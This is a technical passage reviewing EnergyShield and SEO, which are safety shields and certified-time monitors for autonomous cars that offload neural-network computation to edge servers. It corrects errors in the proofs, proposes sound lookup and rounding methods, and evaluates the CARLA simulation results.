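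The design then has to solve two problems. Problem 1 is to build a shield that keeps the car safe when it runs its networks on board. If h is positive at two consecutive samples, the shield must choose an action that keeps h positive at the third, knowing only the state at the first. Problem 2 is to build a monitor that takes a state and an action and returns a number of samples for which holding that action keeps h positive.

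By Theorem 1, the schedule keeps the car safe if the five assumptions hold and both problems have solutions. The proof follows the events in order. The monitor guarantees safety during the wait, the shield can recover when the wait ends, and the car then either starts another safe wait or continues on its own computer.

Lemma 1 offers a solution to Problem 1 by modifying ShieldNN's shield to treat the car as if it were closer to the obstacle by a margin ρ. If the reduced distance still puts the car outside the boundary, the ShieldNN filter works as before. If not, the shield overrides the controller and steers fully left if ξ is zero or positive and fully right if it is negative. The margin is meant to cover the most that the gap between the car and the boundary can shrink in two samples, including any outward shift of the boundary as the heading changes.

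Lemma 2 offers a solution to Problem 2. It uses the looser form of the certified time from the previous section, with the extra √2. The certified time ν solves

√2 · L_h · ‖f0‖ · ν · exp(L_f·ν) = h0,

and the monitor rounds ν down to a whole number of samples and subtracts one, because the state is already one sample old. If the result is negative, the monitor returns zero. The car can solve this equation while it drives or look up the answer in a table.

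The formula could work for other machines, but the bicycle model and this barrier function describe a car on flat ground. *A Method For Safely Scheduling Computing Task Offloads For Autonomous Vehicles*, a University of California technology-transfer listing, also suggests using EnergyShield in drones. A drone would need a different model and barrier function, and both lemmas would need new constants and proofs.

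### A car 20 metres from an obstacle

For example, a car might drive straight at an obstacle 20 metres away at a constant 12.5 metres per second, the speed limit. This example uses the ShieldNN values for r̄ (4 metres) and σ (0.48).

Because the car faces the obstacle, cos(ξ/2) is zero, and

h0 = 0.52/4 − 1/20 = 0.08.

Distance is the only part of the state that is changing, so the state speed ‖f0‖ is 12.5. L_h, the steepest slope of h anywhere in the safe set, is about 0.0635, with distance in metres and angles in radians.

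L_f is about 12.5 per second. The car's motion is most sensitive to its state when the car is moving at right angles to the line between it and the obstacle. A small change in heading then changes the speed at which the car approaches the obstacle by 12.5 metres per second per radian.

With these values, the equation gives a certified time of about 42 milliseconds. The sampling period is 20 milliseconds, so the certified time covers two whole samples, and subtracting one leaves one sample to wait for a reply. If the car drives straight on, it actually takes about 0.98 seconds to reach the boundary.

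The sharp form of the bound, with the √2, gives a certified time of 65 milliseconds, enough for two samples. Without the √2, the certified time would be 52 milliseconds, enough for only one.

### Mistakes that do not make the car less safe

One of several errors in the paper that don't affect safety is in Lemma 2, which, as printed, rounds ν down without first dividing it by the sampling period. Since ν is in seconds, the 42 milliseconds in the example would round to zero, and the car could never offload unless the certified time was at least 2 seconds. Odema and colleagues report waits of four to five samples in their simulations, or 80 to 100 milliseconds, so their software must have included the division and the mistake is only in the notation. They repeat it in the conference version.

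The paper does not explain the factor of √2. It probably comes from measuring a change in state in two ways, by its straight-line length and by the largest change in any single coordinate. The barrier function depends on two coordinates, r and ξ, so the straight-line length can be up to √2 times the largest change. Whatever its origin, the factor can only shorten the certified time.

The proof of Lemma 2 also contains an inequality that is false as printed, because it implies that h can never become negative. The same conclusion follows from the simpler fact that h is at least h0 minus the amount by which it has changed.

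In the preprint, the shield's definition gives the same condition for keeping the filter and for overriding it. The conference version corrects this.

In the proof of Lemma 1, Odema and colleagues make a more substantial error. They claim that steering fully to one side and holding it there keeps the car safe for any length of time. At full lock, the car in ShieldNN turns in a circle with a radius of 4.47 metres. If it starts 4 metres from the obstacle and facing away, this circle takes it back through the centre of the obstacle in just under two seconds. The theorem they cite covers which actions are safe at a given instant, not how long the car can safely hold them. Problem 1 requires the action to be safe for only one sample, which lasts 20 milliseconds, and the car cannot come round the circle in that time.

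### The 236-metre margin

Another error in Lemma 1 would make the shield unusable. To calculate ρ, the proof needs a limit on how quickly the boundary r_min can move as the heading changes. It uses

r̄·σ / (2·(1 − 2σ)²),

which comes to 600 metres per radian for r̄ = 4 and σ = 0.48. The proof also allows the heading angle to change by up to 0.39 radians in two samples, so the boundary could apparently move 235.7 metres. Adding the half-metre that the car can travel in that time gives a margin ρ of about 236 metres.

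With this margin, the shield would apply full steering lock whenever an obstacle was within about 236 metres. The track in the simulations was 100 metres long, so the car would have driven in small circles from the start. The simulated cars completed the track, so their software cannot have used this margin.

The term 1 − 2σ is wrong because it allows cos(ξ/2) to be as low as −1, while the cosine is never below zero for headings between −180 and 180 degrees. The correct term is 1 − σ, which gives a limit of 3.55 metres per radian and a margin of about 1.9 metres. The shield would then take control 9.6 metres from an obstacle directly ahead, or 5.9 metres from one directly behind.

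For σ = 0.48, the printed formula is sound but far too cautious. When σ is above two-thirds, it gives a margin that is too small. At σ = 0.8, for instance, it puts the maximum movement of the boundary at 4.4 metres per radian, but the true maximum is 40. An engineer who used the formula with σ in that range could therefore lose the guarantee.

### Mistakes that affect the guarantee

The schedule can hold an action for one sample longer than the monitor has certified. In the table above, the monitor allows a wait of three samples, so it has certified at least four sampling periods from the measurement at sample 9, which covers the time up to the start of sample 13. But if no reply arrives, the car runs its own networks during sample 13 and keeps the old action until sample 14.

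The same thing happens to the car 20 metres from the obstacle. The monitor certifies 42 milliseconds from the measurement, but after a failed offload the car keeps its action for 60. The car is not in danger, because it has almost a second before it reaches the boundary, but the theorem does not cover the last 18 milliseconds. When the monitor allows no wait, the schedule follows the steps for a failed offload with a wait of one sample, so the car holds its action for two samples when it should have held it for one.

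A reply that arrives on time causes a different problem, because the car applies the server's action for one sample before the next period begins, and the schedule lists no shield check at that point. Even if the shield did check the action, it would be using an old state, so the check would not guarantee safety. In the table, the reply arrives at sample 12, but the latest state is from sample 9 because the perception network does not run again until the reply arrives.

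The monitor also doesn't fully account for the delay in measuring the state. Lemma 2 assumes that the car was already using the new action when it took the measurement, but the car used the previous action for one more sample, and that action may have sent it in a different direction. Subtracting one sample from the result accounts for the time that has passed but not for the different motion.

Suppose a car is travelling at 12.5 metres per second, 4.6 metres from the obstacle, with ξ at 64 degrees. If it steers right with β at −25.8 degrees, it circles the obstacle at a constant distance. Neither r nor ξ changes, so the state speed is zero and, by Lemma 2, the car can hold that action forever.

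Now suppose the car was steering fully left when it took the measurement. By the time it starts steering right, it has moved about 25 centimetres and its heading has changed. It still drives in a circle of radius 4.6 metres, but the centre of the circle is now 46 centimetres from the obstacle. After about 1.2 seconds the car leaves the safe set, although the monitor had certified the hold as permanently safe. The car comes within 4.14 metres of the obstacle at a point where the boundary of the safe set is at 4.32 metres, but it stays outside the 4-metre disc.

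Here, with a margin of 1.9 metres, the shield would not have let the car steer to the right, because the car was too close to the obstacle. The complete system may therefore be safer than the monitor alone. However, the proof of Theorem 1 does not use the margin in this way, and assumes that the monitor's output is sufficient during the wait.

The shield has a similar weakness when the car is heading almost straight at the obstacle. The proof of Lemma 1 treats this case as easy because the shield overrides the controller. But the shield steers left or right based on a heading that is one sample old, and the car may since have turned past the obstacle's centre.

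Suppose a car is 8 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 12.5 metres per second. It points 0.6 degrees to the left of the obstacle's centre and is steering fully right. One sample later it is 7.78 metres away and points 3.5 degrees to the right. It is still in the safe set and should keep steering right, but the shield has only the earlier heading, so it steers fully left. After another sample the car is 7.55 metres away and points almost straight at the obstacle again. The boundary for that heading is 7.66 metres from the obstacle, so the car has left the safe set.

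This example satisfies all the conditions of Problem 1, so Lemma 1 is false for these parameters. A larger margin would not help, because the shield would still choose the wrong side. The car can also swing repeatedly between left and right as it continues towards the obstacle. The proof assumes that the steering can switch instantly from full right to full left, which a real steering system could not do.

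Giving the shield and the monitor the car's predicted state one sample after the measurement solves both problems with old measurements. The car can calculate this state from the measurement, the action it was using at the time, and the bicycle model, which the proof already assumes is exact. The calculation takes only a few arithmetic operations. In the example above, the shield would then receive a state in which the car points to the right of the obstacle, so it would continue to steer right.

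This change also corrects the length of the hold. The certified time would start when the new action takes effect, so the sample that Lemma 2 subtracts could cover the final sample, in which the car runs its own networks. When a reply arrives, the car should keep its old action for that final sample too, and apply the server's action only after the shield has checked it against the new state. For the car 20 metres from the obstacle, the certified time would be slightly shorter, at 41.9 milliseconds, and the car could still wait one sample for a reply.

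## How can the time be looked up cheaply and still be safe?

The monitor is meant to save energy, so the energy it uses reduces the saving. Odema, Ferlez and colleagues (2023) report that running the car's large network once on board uses 113.5 millijoules. *SEO* gives similar figures for the same type of network, 17 milliseconds at 7 watts, or 119 millijoules. A successful offload saves at most that much, minus the energy the radio uses. The monitor also runs when the car is too close to an obstacle to offload, and then it uses energy without saving any.

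Solving the equation for the certified time takes little energy even without a table. A standard root-finder repeats a short calculation a few times, for perhaps a thousand basic operations in all. At a pessimistic 10 nanojoules per operation, that comes to 0.01 millijoules, less than a ten-thousandth of the energy needed to run the network. Odema and colleagues call the numerical solution "not especially burdensome" and suggest a lookup table as a further saving. A table lookup also takes the same short time for every input, so engineers can more easily guarantee that the monitor finishes within its sampling period.

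Odema and colleagues describe a small table that needs only a few arithmetic operations. *SEO* fills its table with the results of "enough evaluations" of the formula, reads it at the start of each interval and rounds the time down to whole sampling periods. Neither paper gives the table's size, the spacing of its entries or a rule for states between entries.

The certified time depends on the distance r, the heading ξ, the speed v and the steering angle β. A straightforward table with 50 values of each would have 50⁴ = 6.25 million entries and take up 6.25 megabytes at one byte per entry. The state speed also depends on the car's acceleration, and 50 values of that would bring the total to 312.5 million entries. Left and right turns mirror each other, which halves both totals. The spacing would still be coarse, with headings about 7 degrees apart.

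### What goes wrong between entries

The simplest lookup returns the nearest entry, which can overstate the time. Suppose a car is driving straight at an obstacle at 12.5 metres per second, with the constants from the 20-metre example in the previous section, and the table has an entry every 5 metres. When the car is at 7.75 metres, the nearest entry is the one for 10 metres, so the lookup returns 20.6 milliseconds. But the car reaches the boundary of the safe set, at 7.69 metres, in 4.6 milliseconds.

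Closer entries reduce the error but don't remove it. With an entry every metre, a car at 7.70 metres gets the time for 8 metres, which is 4.2 milliseconds, when it has only 0.6 milliseconds left. EnergyShield's rounding happens to hide both errors, because neither time leaves any samples after the monitor subtracts one.

Linear interpolation between neighbouring entries can overstate the certified time, even after rounding to whole samples. For a car 20 metres from the obstacle and heading straight for it, the formula gives 72.2 milliseconds at 5 metres per second and 48.5 at 10. At 7.5 metres per second, interpolation gives 60.4 milliseconds, or three whole samples, while the formula gives 57.7 milliseconds, or only two. As speed increases, the certified time falls steeply at first and then more gently, so a straight line between two points on the curve lies above it. As a function of distance,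 the curve for this car bends the other way, so interpolating between distances would be safe.

The extra sample does not endanger the car at 20 metres, which would take 1.6 seconds to reach the boundary, but the proof covers only the time the formula gives. An engineer who wants the formula's safety margin to cover errors in the table has to prove that the margin is large enough in every state, including those close to the boundary. More evaluations do not prove this, because no finite number of them bounds the values in between.

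### Two sound ways to fill the table

One sound method is to divide the states and actions into cells and store the shortest certified time in each cell. An engineer can get a safe value by putting the cell's lowest h and highest state speed into the formula, even if they occur at different points. The lowest h is easy to find because it occurs at the shortest distance and the heading closest to the obstacle. The highest state speed may occur in the middle of a cell, so checking the corners is not enough. Interval arithmetic, which carries an upper and a lower limit through every step of a calculation, gives a safe limit for the whole cell.

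Larger cells give shorter guaranteed times. If a cell runs from 17.5 to 22.5 metres, a car at 20 metres gets the time for 17.5 metres, 39.6 milliseconds, which is just too short for its second sample, so it cannot offload at all. With a cell from 19.5 to 20.5 metres, it gets 41.6 milliseconds, which is enough for both samples.

The other rule evaluates at the centre of each cell and subtracts a correction for the cell's width. Correcting h is easier than correcting the time, because the Lipschitz constant L_h already limits how much h can differ from its value at the centre. The state speed also needs an upward correction.

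Using L_h makes the correction large. In a cell 1 metre long, no point is more than half a metre from the centre, so h could be lower by up to 0.5 × 0.0635 = 0.032. Subtracting that from the 0.08 at 20 metres leaves 0.048, enough for only one sample. To keep the second sample, the cell would have to be less than about 19 centimetres long. But L_h is the steepest slope anywhere in the safe set, and at 20 metres h changes by only about 0.0025 per metre. Using the steepest slope inside the cell instead reduces the correction to 0.0013, which allows a second sample.

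Ferlez and colleagues use a correction of this kind in the program that checks their barrier function. At each grid point, the program compares the function's value with the product of √2, the grid spacing and the function's slope. If the value is smaller, the program makes the grid ten times finer and starts again.

As printed, the program uses the slope at the grid point instead of the steepest slope nearby, so a function that is flat at every grid point can pass even if it dips below zero between them. On a grid with a spacing of 0.1, the function 0.5 + cos(20πx) equals 1.5 and has zero slope at every grid point, but falls to −0.5 halfway between them. The functions in ShieldNN vary much more gently, so the error may never matter there. A program that builds tables for other machines should use the steepest slope in each cell.

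### Four comparisons instead of a table

The monitor needs only the number of whole samples in the certified time, and it can find that number without calculating the time. The left-hand side of the equation in Lemma 2 increases with the certified time ν. The certified time is therefore at least k samples exactly when

h0 ≥ √2 · L_h · ‖f0‖ · kT · exp(L_f·kT).

If the constants are fixed, an engineer can calculate everything on the right except ‖f0‖ in advance. The answer then depends on a single number, h0/‖f0‖, and the 6.25 million entries shrink to one stored multiplier for each value of k. For the car in the example, the first four multipliers are 0.0023, 0.0059, 0.0114 and 0.0195. At a state speed of 12.5, they give these thresholds:

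| Whole samples certified | Lowest h0 | Shortest distance if the car faces the obstacle | Samples the car may wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 | 9.9 metres | 0 |
| 2 | 0.074 | 17.9 metres | 1 |
| 3 | 0.143 | None | 2 |
| 4 | 0.244 | None | 3 |

The car at 20 metres has an h0 of 0.08, so it passes the first two tests and may wait one sample, as before. For a car facing the obstacle, h is 0.13 − 1/r, which never reaches 0.143, so at top speed the car can never wait more than one sample, however far away the obstacle is. Even for a car facing directly away, h stays below 0.25. A fifth sample would require 0.392, so four comparisons cover every state with a state speed of 12.5.

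The thresholds fall in proportion to the state speed. Suppose a car is driving in a straight line at 12.5 metres per second, with the obstacle 20 metres directly to its side. Its state speed is 0.625, because its distance from the obstacle is momentarily constant and its heading relative to the obstacle changes slowly. Its h0 is 0.165, enough for ten samples. A monitor with four multipliers would return four, which is sound. An engineer who wants the monitor to return longer times can add one multiplier for each further sample.

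Calculating h0 and ‖f0‖ takes a few sines and cosines and two divisions. After checking that h0 is not negative, the monitor can avoid a square root by comparing the squares of both sides. Multiplying by ‖f0‖ instead of dividing by it avoids a division by zero when the car is circling the obstacle and its state speed is zero.

An even simpler monitor can ignore the actual state speed and always assume the worst case. At constant road speed, this car's state speed never exceeds about 12.8. Using that bound raises the thresholds to 0.030, 0.076 and 0.146 and makes the fourth unreachable, so the monitor needs only h and three comparisons. However, it guarantees the side-on car only three samples instead of ten.

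The sharp form of the bound works the same way, with thresholds of L_h·‖f0‖·(exp(L_f·kT) − 1)/L_f. At a state speed of 12.5, the first four thresholds are 0.018, 0.041, 0.071 and 0.109.

### When a larger table is worth the memory

The single ratio is enough only because L_h and L_f are the same everywhere. The L_f of 12.5 per second is the worst case at top speed, and at 5 metres per second it falls to about 5. The lower constant raises the certified time from 72 to 105 milliseconds, or from three samples to five, for a car at that speed facing an obstacle 20 metres away. An engineer can get this benefit by storing ten multipliers for each of ten speed ranges, or 100 numbers in total. Each set has to cover every speed the car could reach during the hold, so an accelerating car may need the multipliers for a higher range.

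Engineers could simulate exit times before the car is on the road and store them in a much larger table. For the car at 20 metres and top speed, the exit time is about 0.98 seconds, or 49 whole samples instead of two. The table would have to be indexed by the state and the steering angle, because these times do not depend only on h0/‖f0‖.

Speed does not change the car's path in the bicycle model, so the table does not need it as an input. The table can store the distance the car can travel before leaving the safe set, and the monitor can calculate the time from that distance, the speed and the held acceleration. With 50 values each of r, ξ and β, the table has 125,000 entries, or 62,500 if it uses left-right symmetry.

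Simulating only the centre of each cell is still not sound, because a car that starts elsewhere in the cell may leave sooner. By the same Grönwall argument as before, the gap between two paths can grow by a factor of up to exp(L_f·t). With an L_f of 12.5, this factor is 3.5 after 100 milliseconds, and correcting for it is practical if the cells are small. After 0.98 seconds the factor is over 200,000, so a gap of 1 millimetre could in theory grow to more than 200 metres. The correction is therefore practical for waits of a few samples, but certifying most of the 0.98 seconds requires a method that follows the whole cell forward in time, such as the reachability calculations in a later section.

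### Rounding in the safe direction

Small low-power processors often use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed unit. Suppose the unit for h is 1/1024, so that every value of h from 0 to 0.25 fits in one byte. A car facing the obstacle at 17.7 metres has an h of 75.3 units, and the threshold for two samples is 75.8. The car should fail the test, but if the software drops the fractions, both numbers become 75 and the car passes.

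Rounding h down and the threshold up fixes this. The car's h is then 75 and the threshold is 76, so the car fails the check. The car at 20 metres has an h of 81.9 units, which rounds down to 81, so it still gets two samples.

Every step of the calculation needs to round in the direction that makes the guaranteed time shorter. The software should round the state speed up and the number of samples down. Inside h, it should round 1/r up, because the formula subtracts it. If the software uses a quick approximation of the cosine, it has to allow for the approximation's largest error in the same direction. Rounding only the final answer down, as *SEO* does, doesn't correct a table entry that was already too long. If the car's state lies outside the table's range, the monitor should return zero.

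### A steering filter made of straight lines

The shield also takes little computation to run, and its design follows the same principle of allowing errors only on the safe side. Ferlez and colleagues build it from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which many neural networks use. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Adding one ReLU to a straight line puts one bend in it, so a curve made of ten straight pieces takes nine ReLUs.

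The curve gives the lowest safe steering angle, β, at each heading, ξ. With the ShieldNN values used earlier, β must be at least 19.6 degrees when ξ is 150 degrees, and at least 24.1 degrees when ξ is 180. Between these headings the curve is concave (it bulges upward), so its tangents, the straight lines that touch it, never pass below it. Ferlez and colleagues join pieces of these tangents into a network, N0, whose output is therefore never below the minimum safe angle.

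At a heading of 165 degrees, for instance, the true minimum steering angle is 22.7 degrees. Tangents drawn at 150 and 180 degrees give 23.5, so the shield steers slightly more than it has to. Interpolating between the two known values would give 21.8 degrees, which is unsafe. Adding tangents brings the network closer to the true limit, so the shield interferes less with the controller. Ferlez and colleagues also mention training N0 on samples of the limit, but that network would need a separate proof for the headings between the samples.

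Left and right mirror each other, so the same network also supplies the upper limit, and the complete filter is

safe steering = min{ max{ N0(ξ), β }, −N0(−ξ) }.

The original formula has β instead of ξ inside N0, evidently a misprint, since the limits depend on the heading. A single ReLU unit can compute the maximum, because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), and another can compute the minimum similarly.

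Odema and colleagues state that EnergyShield's changes to the shield (the margin ρ and the full steering lock) take only two more ReLU units. Two units can produce a steep ramp up to full lock, but not the instant switch in the paper's definition, because the output of a ReLU network is continuous. The ramp should therefore start farther out, so that the steering reaches full lock by the distance where the definition requires it.

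## What did the driving simulations show?

Odema and colleagues tested EnergyShield in the CARLA simulator, measuring how much energy offloading saved and how often the car finished a track without hitting anyone. With the shield on, the car never had a collision, and its main controller used up to 54.6 per cent less energy. However, the shield accounts for the lack of collisions. *SEO* used a similar track to test a scheme that switches off some of the car's detectors and sensors. Neither paper compared a certified time with the true exit time.

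### The track, the car and the server

The car drove along 100 metres of simulated motorway with four pedestrians in its path. The first stood about 40 metres from the start, the others followed at roughly even intervals, and their positions could vary by up to 10 metres along the road. In a "noisy" version, the software also shifted each pedestrian at random, typically by about 1.5 metres, both along and across the road.

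The controller had three trained parts. ResNet-152, a large image-recognition network, located objects in the camera picture. A second network summarised the same picture as 64 numbers. An agent trained by reinforcement learning combined both outputs with the car's speed, acceleration and steering angle, and chose the steering and throttle. The agent was trained without the shield or the noise. Training rewarded it for driving at 40 kilometres per hour, staying near the lane centre and keeping its distance from obstacles.

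Odema and colleagues measured the network's energy use on an Nvidia computer for self-driving cars, but used models for the rest of the energy calculation. They took the Wi-Fi radio's power use from a published model and drew the connection speed at random. They modelled the server as a queue under 97 per cent load, in which each waiting task adds 1 millisecond. The standard formula for such a queue gives an average delay of about 32 milliseconds. The car predicted each delay from the previous five.

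The simulations compared running everything on board with two ways of offloading. In eager mode, the car starts a new offloading period as soon as a reply arrives. In uniform mode, it waits until the monitor's deadline, even if the reply arrives early.

Uniform mode saves more energy because its periods are longer and each period ends with one on-board run of the networks, so the networks run on board less often. If a reply arrives after one sample, an eager period lasts two samples, so eager mode can save at most 50 per cent. A uniform period with a four-sample wait lasts five samples and could save up to 80 per cent, minus the energy the radio uses.

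The description of uniform mode doesn't specify which action the car applies between an early reply and the deadline. If the car switches to the server's action, the certified time is no longer valid, because the monitor calculated it for the previous action. If the car keeps the previous action, the certified time is still valid, but the car makes less use of its controller's latest decision.

### Energy savings and completed runs

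The car made 35 runs in each combination of mode, shield setting and track version. These are the results for the main controller:

| Shield | Pedestrian positions | Completed, on board | Completed, eager | Completed, uniform | Energy saved, eager | Energy saved, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Regular | 65.7% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 20.0% | 40.4% |
| Off | Noisy | 22.9% | 34.3% | 22.9% | 20.7% | 46.6% |
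| On | Regular | 100% | 100% | 100% | 24.3% | 54.6% |
| On | Noisy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 24.3% | 53.2% |

The shield prevented collisions and also increased the savings. Odema and colleagues explain that the shield steered the car around the pedestrians, so the car was side-on to them more often. In that position, the monitor more often allowed waits of four to five samples.

The percentages cover only the energy the computer uses to run the network, above its idle power. Offloading does not save the idle power, because the computer has to stay on in case a reply is late. Running the network uses 113.5 millijoules every 20 milliseconds, an average of 5.7 watts. The largest saving in the table is therefore about 3 watts, which is tiny compared with the power needed to move a car. Odema and colleagues have in mind cars with tens of cameras and other sensors, which could save more, but they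 did not simulate one.

### What the shield did and what the monitor did

With the shield off, the monitor kept running, but cars still collided. Across the eager and uniform modes, 70 of the 140 runs without the shield failed. Close to a pedestrian, the monitor returns zero and the car computes its next action on board, but without the shield nothing prevents that action from steering the car into the pedestrian.

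Without the shield, cars that ran everything on board, and so never waited for a server, failed 39 of their 70 runs. Cars failed 34 runs in eager mode and 36 in uniform mode. Differences this small could easily be chance, so the table doesn't show that waiting for replies caused more collisions, or that the certified times were too long.

With the shield on, the cars that ran everything on board also completed every run. The shield was therefore enough to prevent collisions in this test, with or without offloading. This is consistent with the monitor working as intended, but it does not show that the car needed the monitor.

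Odema and colleagues could have tested whether the monitor was needed to prevent collisions by keeping the shield on and replacing the monitor with a fixed wait of, say, five samples. The car might have completed every run that way too. At its top speed of 12.5 metres per second, it travels 1.25 metres in five samples. In ShieldNN's simulations, the edge of the forbidden disc was 1.7 metres farther out than the distance at which a collision became possible. If EnergyShield used the same disc, the car could have continued past the edge for all five samples without a collision.

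For the same reason, counting collisions is a weak test of a certified time. A car can leave the safe set before that time is up and return without hitting a pedestrian, and this would not show up in the completion rates.

There were also too few runs to rule out occasional collisions. If 35 runs pass without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 8 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. For all 210 shielded runs with the main controller, the upper limit is 1.4 per cent, assuming the runs are comparable. Collisions still occurred in some settings in the original ShieldNN tests, so a small remaining rate is plausible.

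### Savings at different distances

The car saved more energy when the nearest pedestrian was farther away. Within 4 metres, it used almost as much energy as when it ran everything on board. At 13 metres, with the shield on and noisy positions, eager mode saved 32 per cent and uniform mode 66 per cent. Beyond 20 metres, the savings were 33 and 67 per cent in every setting. As its designers intended, the monitor restricted offloading near pedestrians and permitted it farther away.

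The 67 per cent saving is hard to reconcile with the published formula. On this track, a car more than 20 metres from the nearest pedestrian was mostly approaching the first one. With ShieldNN's values for r̄ and σ and the Lipschitz constants worked out earlier, the formula allows a car driving at 40 kilometres per hour straight at a pedestrian 20 to 40 metres away to wait only one sample. That limits the saving to 50 per cent, even if the radio uses no energy.

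The simulation may have used a different safe set, smaller Lipschitz constants or another way of counting energy. Odema and colleagues do not list the values they used, so readers cannot check whether the certified times in these runs were sound.

### Slower connections

A separate experiment varied the wireless speed and the server delay in uniform mode. With a speed setting of 20 megabits per second and a delay of 1 millisecond, the car's median energy use was 45 per cent of the on-board figure. With a speed setting of 10 megabits per second and a delay of 50 milliseconds, it was 93 per cent.

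The paper's abstract lists savings of 24 to 54 per cent "across a range of wireless conditions and edge delays", which is misleading because those two figures are the results for eager and uniform modes under the default conditions.

Odema and colleagues also counted how often an offload took more than one sampling period. The median share was low at both extremes, at 7 per cent on the fast connection and 8 per cent with the slow server. Most replies on the fast connection arrived within one period. With the slow server, the car often predicted that the reply would miss the deadline and ran the networks itself.

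This prediction saves energy, but it also means the slow-server runs seldom tested what happens when a deadline expires. After a failed offload, the published schedule can hold an action for one sample longer than the monitor has certified. Testing this weakness would require many requests whose replies unexpectedly fail to arrive. The results of these wireless tests cover energy and transmission, not collisions.

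### Four controllers with different driving habits

Odema and colleagues trained three more controllers and repeated the main tests. The controllers differed mainly in how far they drove from the lane centre. This table gives that distance and the completion rate for cars that ran everything on board, and the energy saving in uniform mode with the shield on and noisy positions:

| Controller | Distance from lane centre, shield off | Distance from lane centre, shield on | Completed with shield off, regular / noisy | Energy saved |
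|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (main) | 0.9 m | 2.9 m | 65.7% / 22.9% | 53% |
| 2 | 2.3 m | 3.5 m | 100% / 97.1% | 60% |
| 3 | 5.5 m | 5.5 m | 100% / 100% | 63% |
| 4 | 5.8 m | 5.9 m | 100% / 100% | 65% |

(The distances are for regular positions.)

All four controllers completed every run with the shield on, but only the first provides much evidence about the shield. The third and fourth never collided without it, and the second collided only once in each of two sets of 35 unshielded runs, both with noisy positions.

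Controllers that stayed farther from the pedestrians saved more energy, as would be expected from the monitor's formula. But the third and fourth did this by driving more than 5 metres from the lane centre, in lanes that happened to be empty, which other traffic might have made impossible. The shield also worsened the main controller's lane keeping, more than tripling its average distance from the lane centre.

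### Switching off detectors and sensors

In *SEO*, the networks that the shield does not need can offload their work to a server or stay off for a while. Unless a server has already replied, each network must start running on board early enough to finish by the deadline. A new deadline then applies.

In the tests, these networks were two copies of the ResNet-152 detector, one normally running every 20 milliseconds and the other every 40. With a deadline of four 20-millisecond periods, the faster detector can skip three of its four runs, a 75 per cent reduction, and the slower one can skip one of its two, a 50 per cent reduction. With a deadline of two periods, the slower detector cannot skip any runs.

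The car drove on a 100-metre road with obstacles in the final third. The main results are averages over 25 runs. The savings below are averages for the two detectors, and the deadlines are in 20-millisecond periods:

| Shield | Obstacles | Saved by offloading | Saved by switching detectors off | Average deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 | 88.6% | 42.9% | 3.67 |
| Off | 2 | 24.6% | 17.5% | 2.29 |
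| Off | 4 | 16.8% | 11.9% | 1.92 |
| On | 0 | 89.9% | 43.8% | 3.70 |
| On | 2 | 39.5% | 24.3% | 2.61 |
| On | 4 | 43.1% | 22.6% | 2.53 |

The 89.9 per cent saving in *SEO*'s abstract is the result for an empty road. With four obstacles and the shield on, offloading saved less than half as much on average, with the faster detector saving 65.9 per cent and the slower one 20.3 per cent.

Offloading can save more here than in EnergyShield because a reply from the server can completely replace the on-board run. The percentages also exclude the network that supplies the shield's information. That network must always run, so the percentages overstate the saving for the whole system.

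The average deadline was only about 3.7 periods, or 74 milliseconds, even with no obstacle on the road. *SEO* does not explain how it calculated a deadline without an obstacle to measure from. The formula would still give a finite time for a very distant obstacle, because h levels off as the distance grows.

Rounding the certified time down to whole periods matters when deadlines are this short. A certified time of 70 milliseconds contains three periods of 20 milliseconds but only two of 25. When *SEO* lengthened the base period to 25 milliseconds, the average saving from offloading with the shield on fell from 43.1 to 21.1 per cent. With the shield off, the slower detector could no longer switch off.

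*SEO* also calculated the effect of switching off the sensors. For sensors read every 20 milliseconds, the average savings were 37.5 per cent for a camera, 34.8 per cent for a radar and 32.7 per cent for a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. These figures include each sensor's detection network. The radar and lidar percentages are lower because their motors must keep turning. The paper's power figures imply savings of about 10 watts for the radar, 6 for the lidar and 3 for the camera, so the radar saves the most power even though the camera has the highest percentage.

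These results are not evidence that the scheme prevents collisions, because *SEO* averaged only runs in which the car completed the route without colliding. It does not report how many runs, if any, it left out. If it excluded runs with collisions, the savings with the shield off are probably also too high, since the agent would have happened to keep a safer distance in the remaining runs.

### Is the deadline a time to collision?

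*SEO* describes its deadline in several ways that give different guarantees. It defines the deadline as the longest time the car can keep its current action before becoming unsafe, which is the exit time. In an example, it calls this the "time-to-collision", although the end point may be a safety boundary around the obstacle. For the calculation, it refers to EnergyShield's formula, which gives a lower bound on the exit time.

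For the car in the earlier example, driving at 12.5 metres per second towards an obstacle 20 metres away, EnergyShield's formula certifies 42 milliseconds. The car leaves the safe set after 0.98 seconds, enters the 4-metre disc after 1.28 seconds and could hit the obstacle after about 1.4 seconds. In 20-millisecond periods, these four times are 2, 49, 64 and 70. The average deadlines in the simulations were two to four periods, which suggests that the software used EnergyShield's formula. An engineer who took "time-to-collision" literally would instead get a deadline that ends after the car has left the safe set, when the shield's proof no longer applies.

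The deadline also has a different role in *SEO* than in EnergyShield. In EnergyShield, the car holds one action while it waits, so the certified time directly limits the risk of holding that action. In *SEO*, the controller chooses a new action in every period and the shield checks it against a fresh state, so a time certified for the first action does not cover the later ones.

Safety in *SEO* therefore comes from the shield, and the scheme has no safety guarantee with the shield off. The shield does not use the detectors' results and would work the same way with a longer deadline. The deadline limits how old the detectors' information can get, and a shorter one may help the controller drive smoothly and need fewer corrections.

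### Conditions the simulations did not cover

Comparing certified times with exit times would have been easy in a simulator. At any moment, the software could save the car's state, hold the current action and record when h reached zero. Thousands of such trials would have shown whether any certified time exceeded the actual exit time, and how much shorter the certified times typically were.

Both papers took the car's distance and heading directly from CARLA instead of estimating them from sensor data. This satisfied the theorem's assumption of an exact state, but a real car would need a perception network, which makes mistakes. The runs provide some evidence that the shield tolerates an inexact model of the car's motion, because CARLA simulates a four-wheeled vehicle and the proof uses the simpler bicycle model.

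The theorem assumes a single fixed obstacle, and neither paper reports a test with moving ones. EnergyShield measured the car's state relative to the nearest of the four pedestrians, who is not always the one in most danger. Suppose one pedestrian is 6 metres directly behind the car and another is 7 metres straight ahead. With ShieldNN's parameter values, h is 0.083 for the pedestrian behind and −0.013 for the one ahead. The monitor would classify the car as safe even though it is already outside the safe set for the pedestrian ahead. It should calculate a time for every obstacle and use the shortest.

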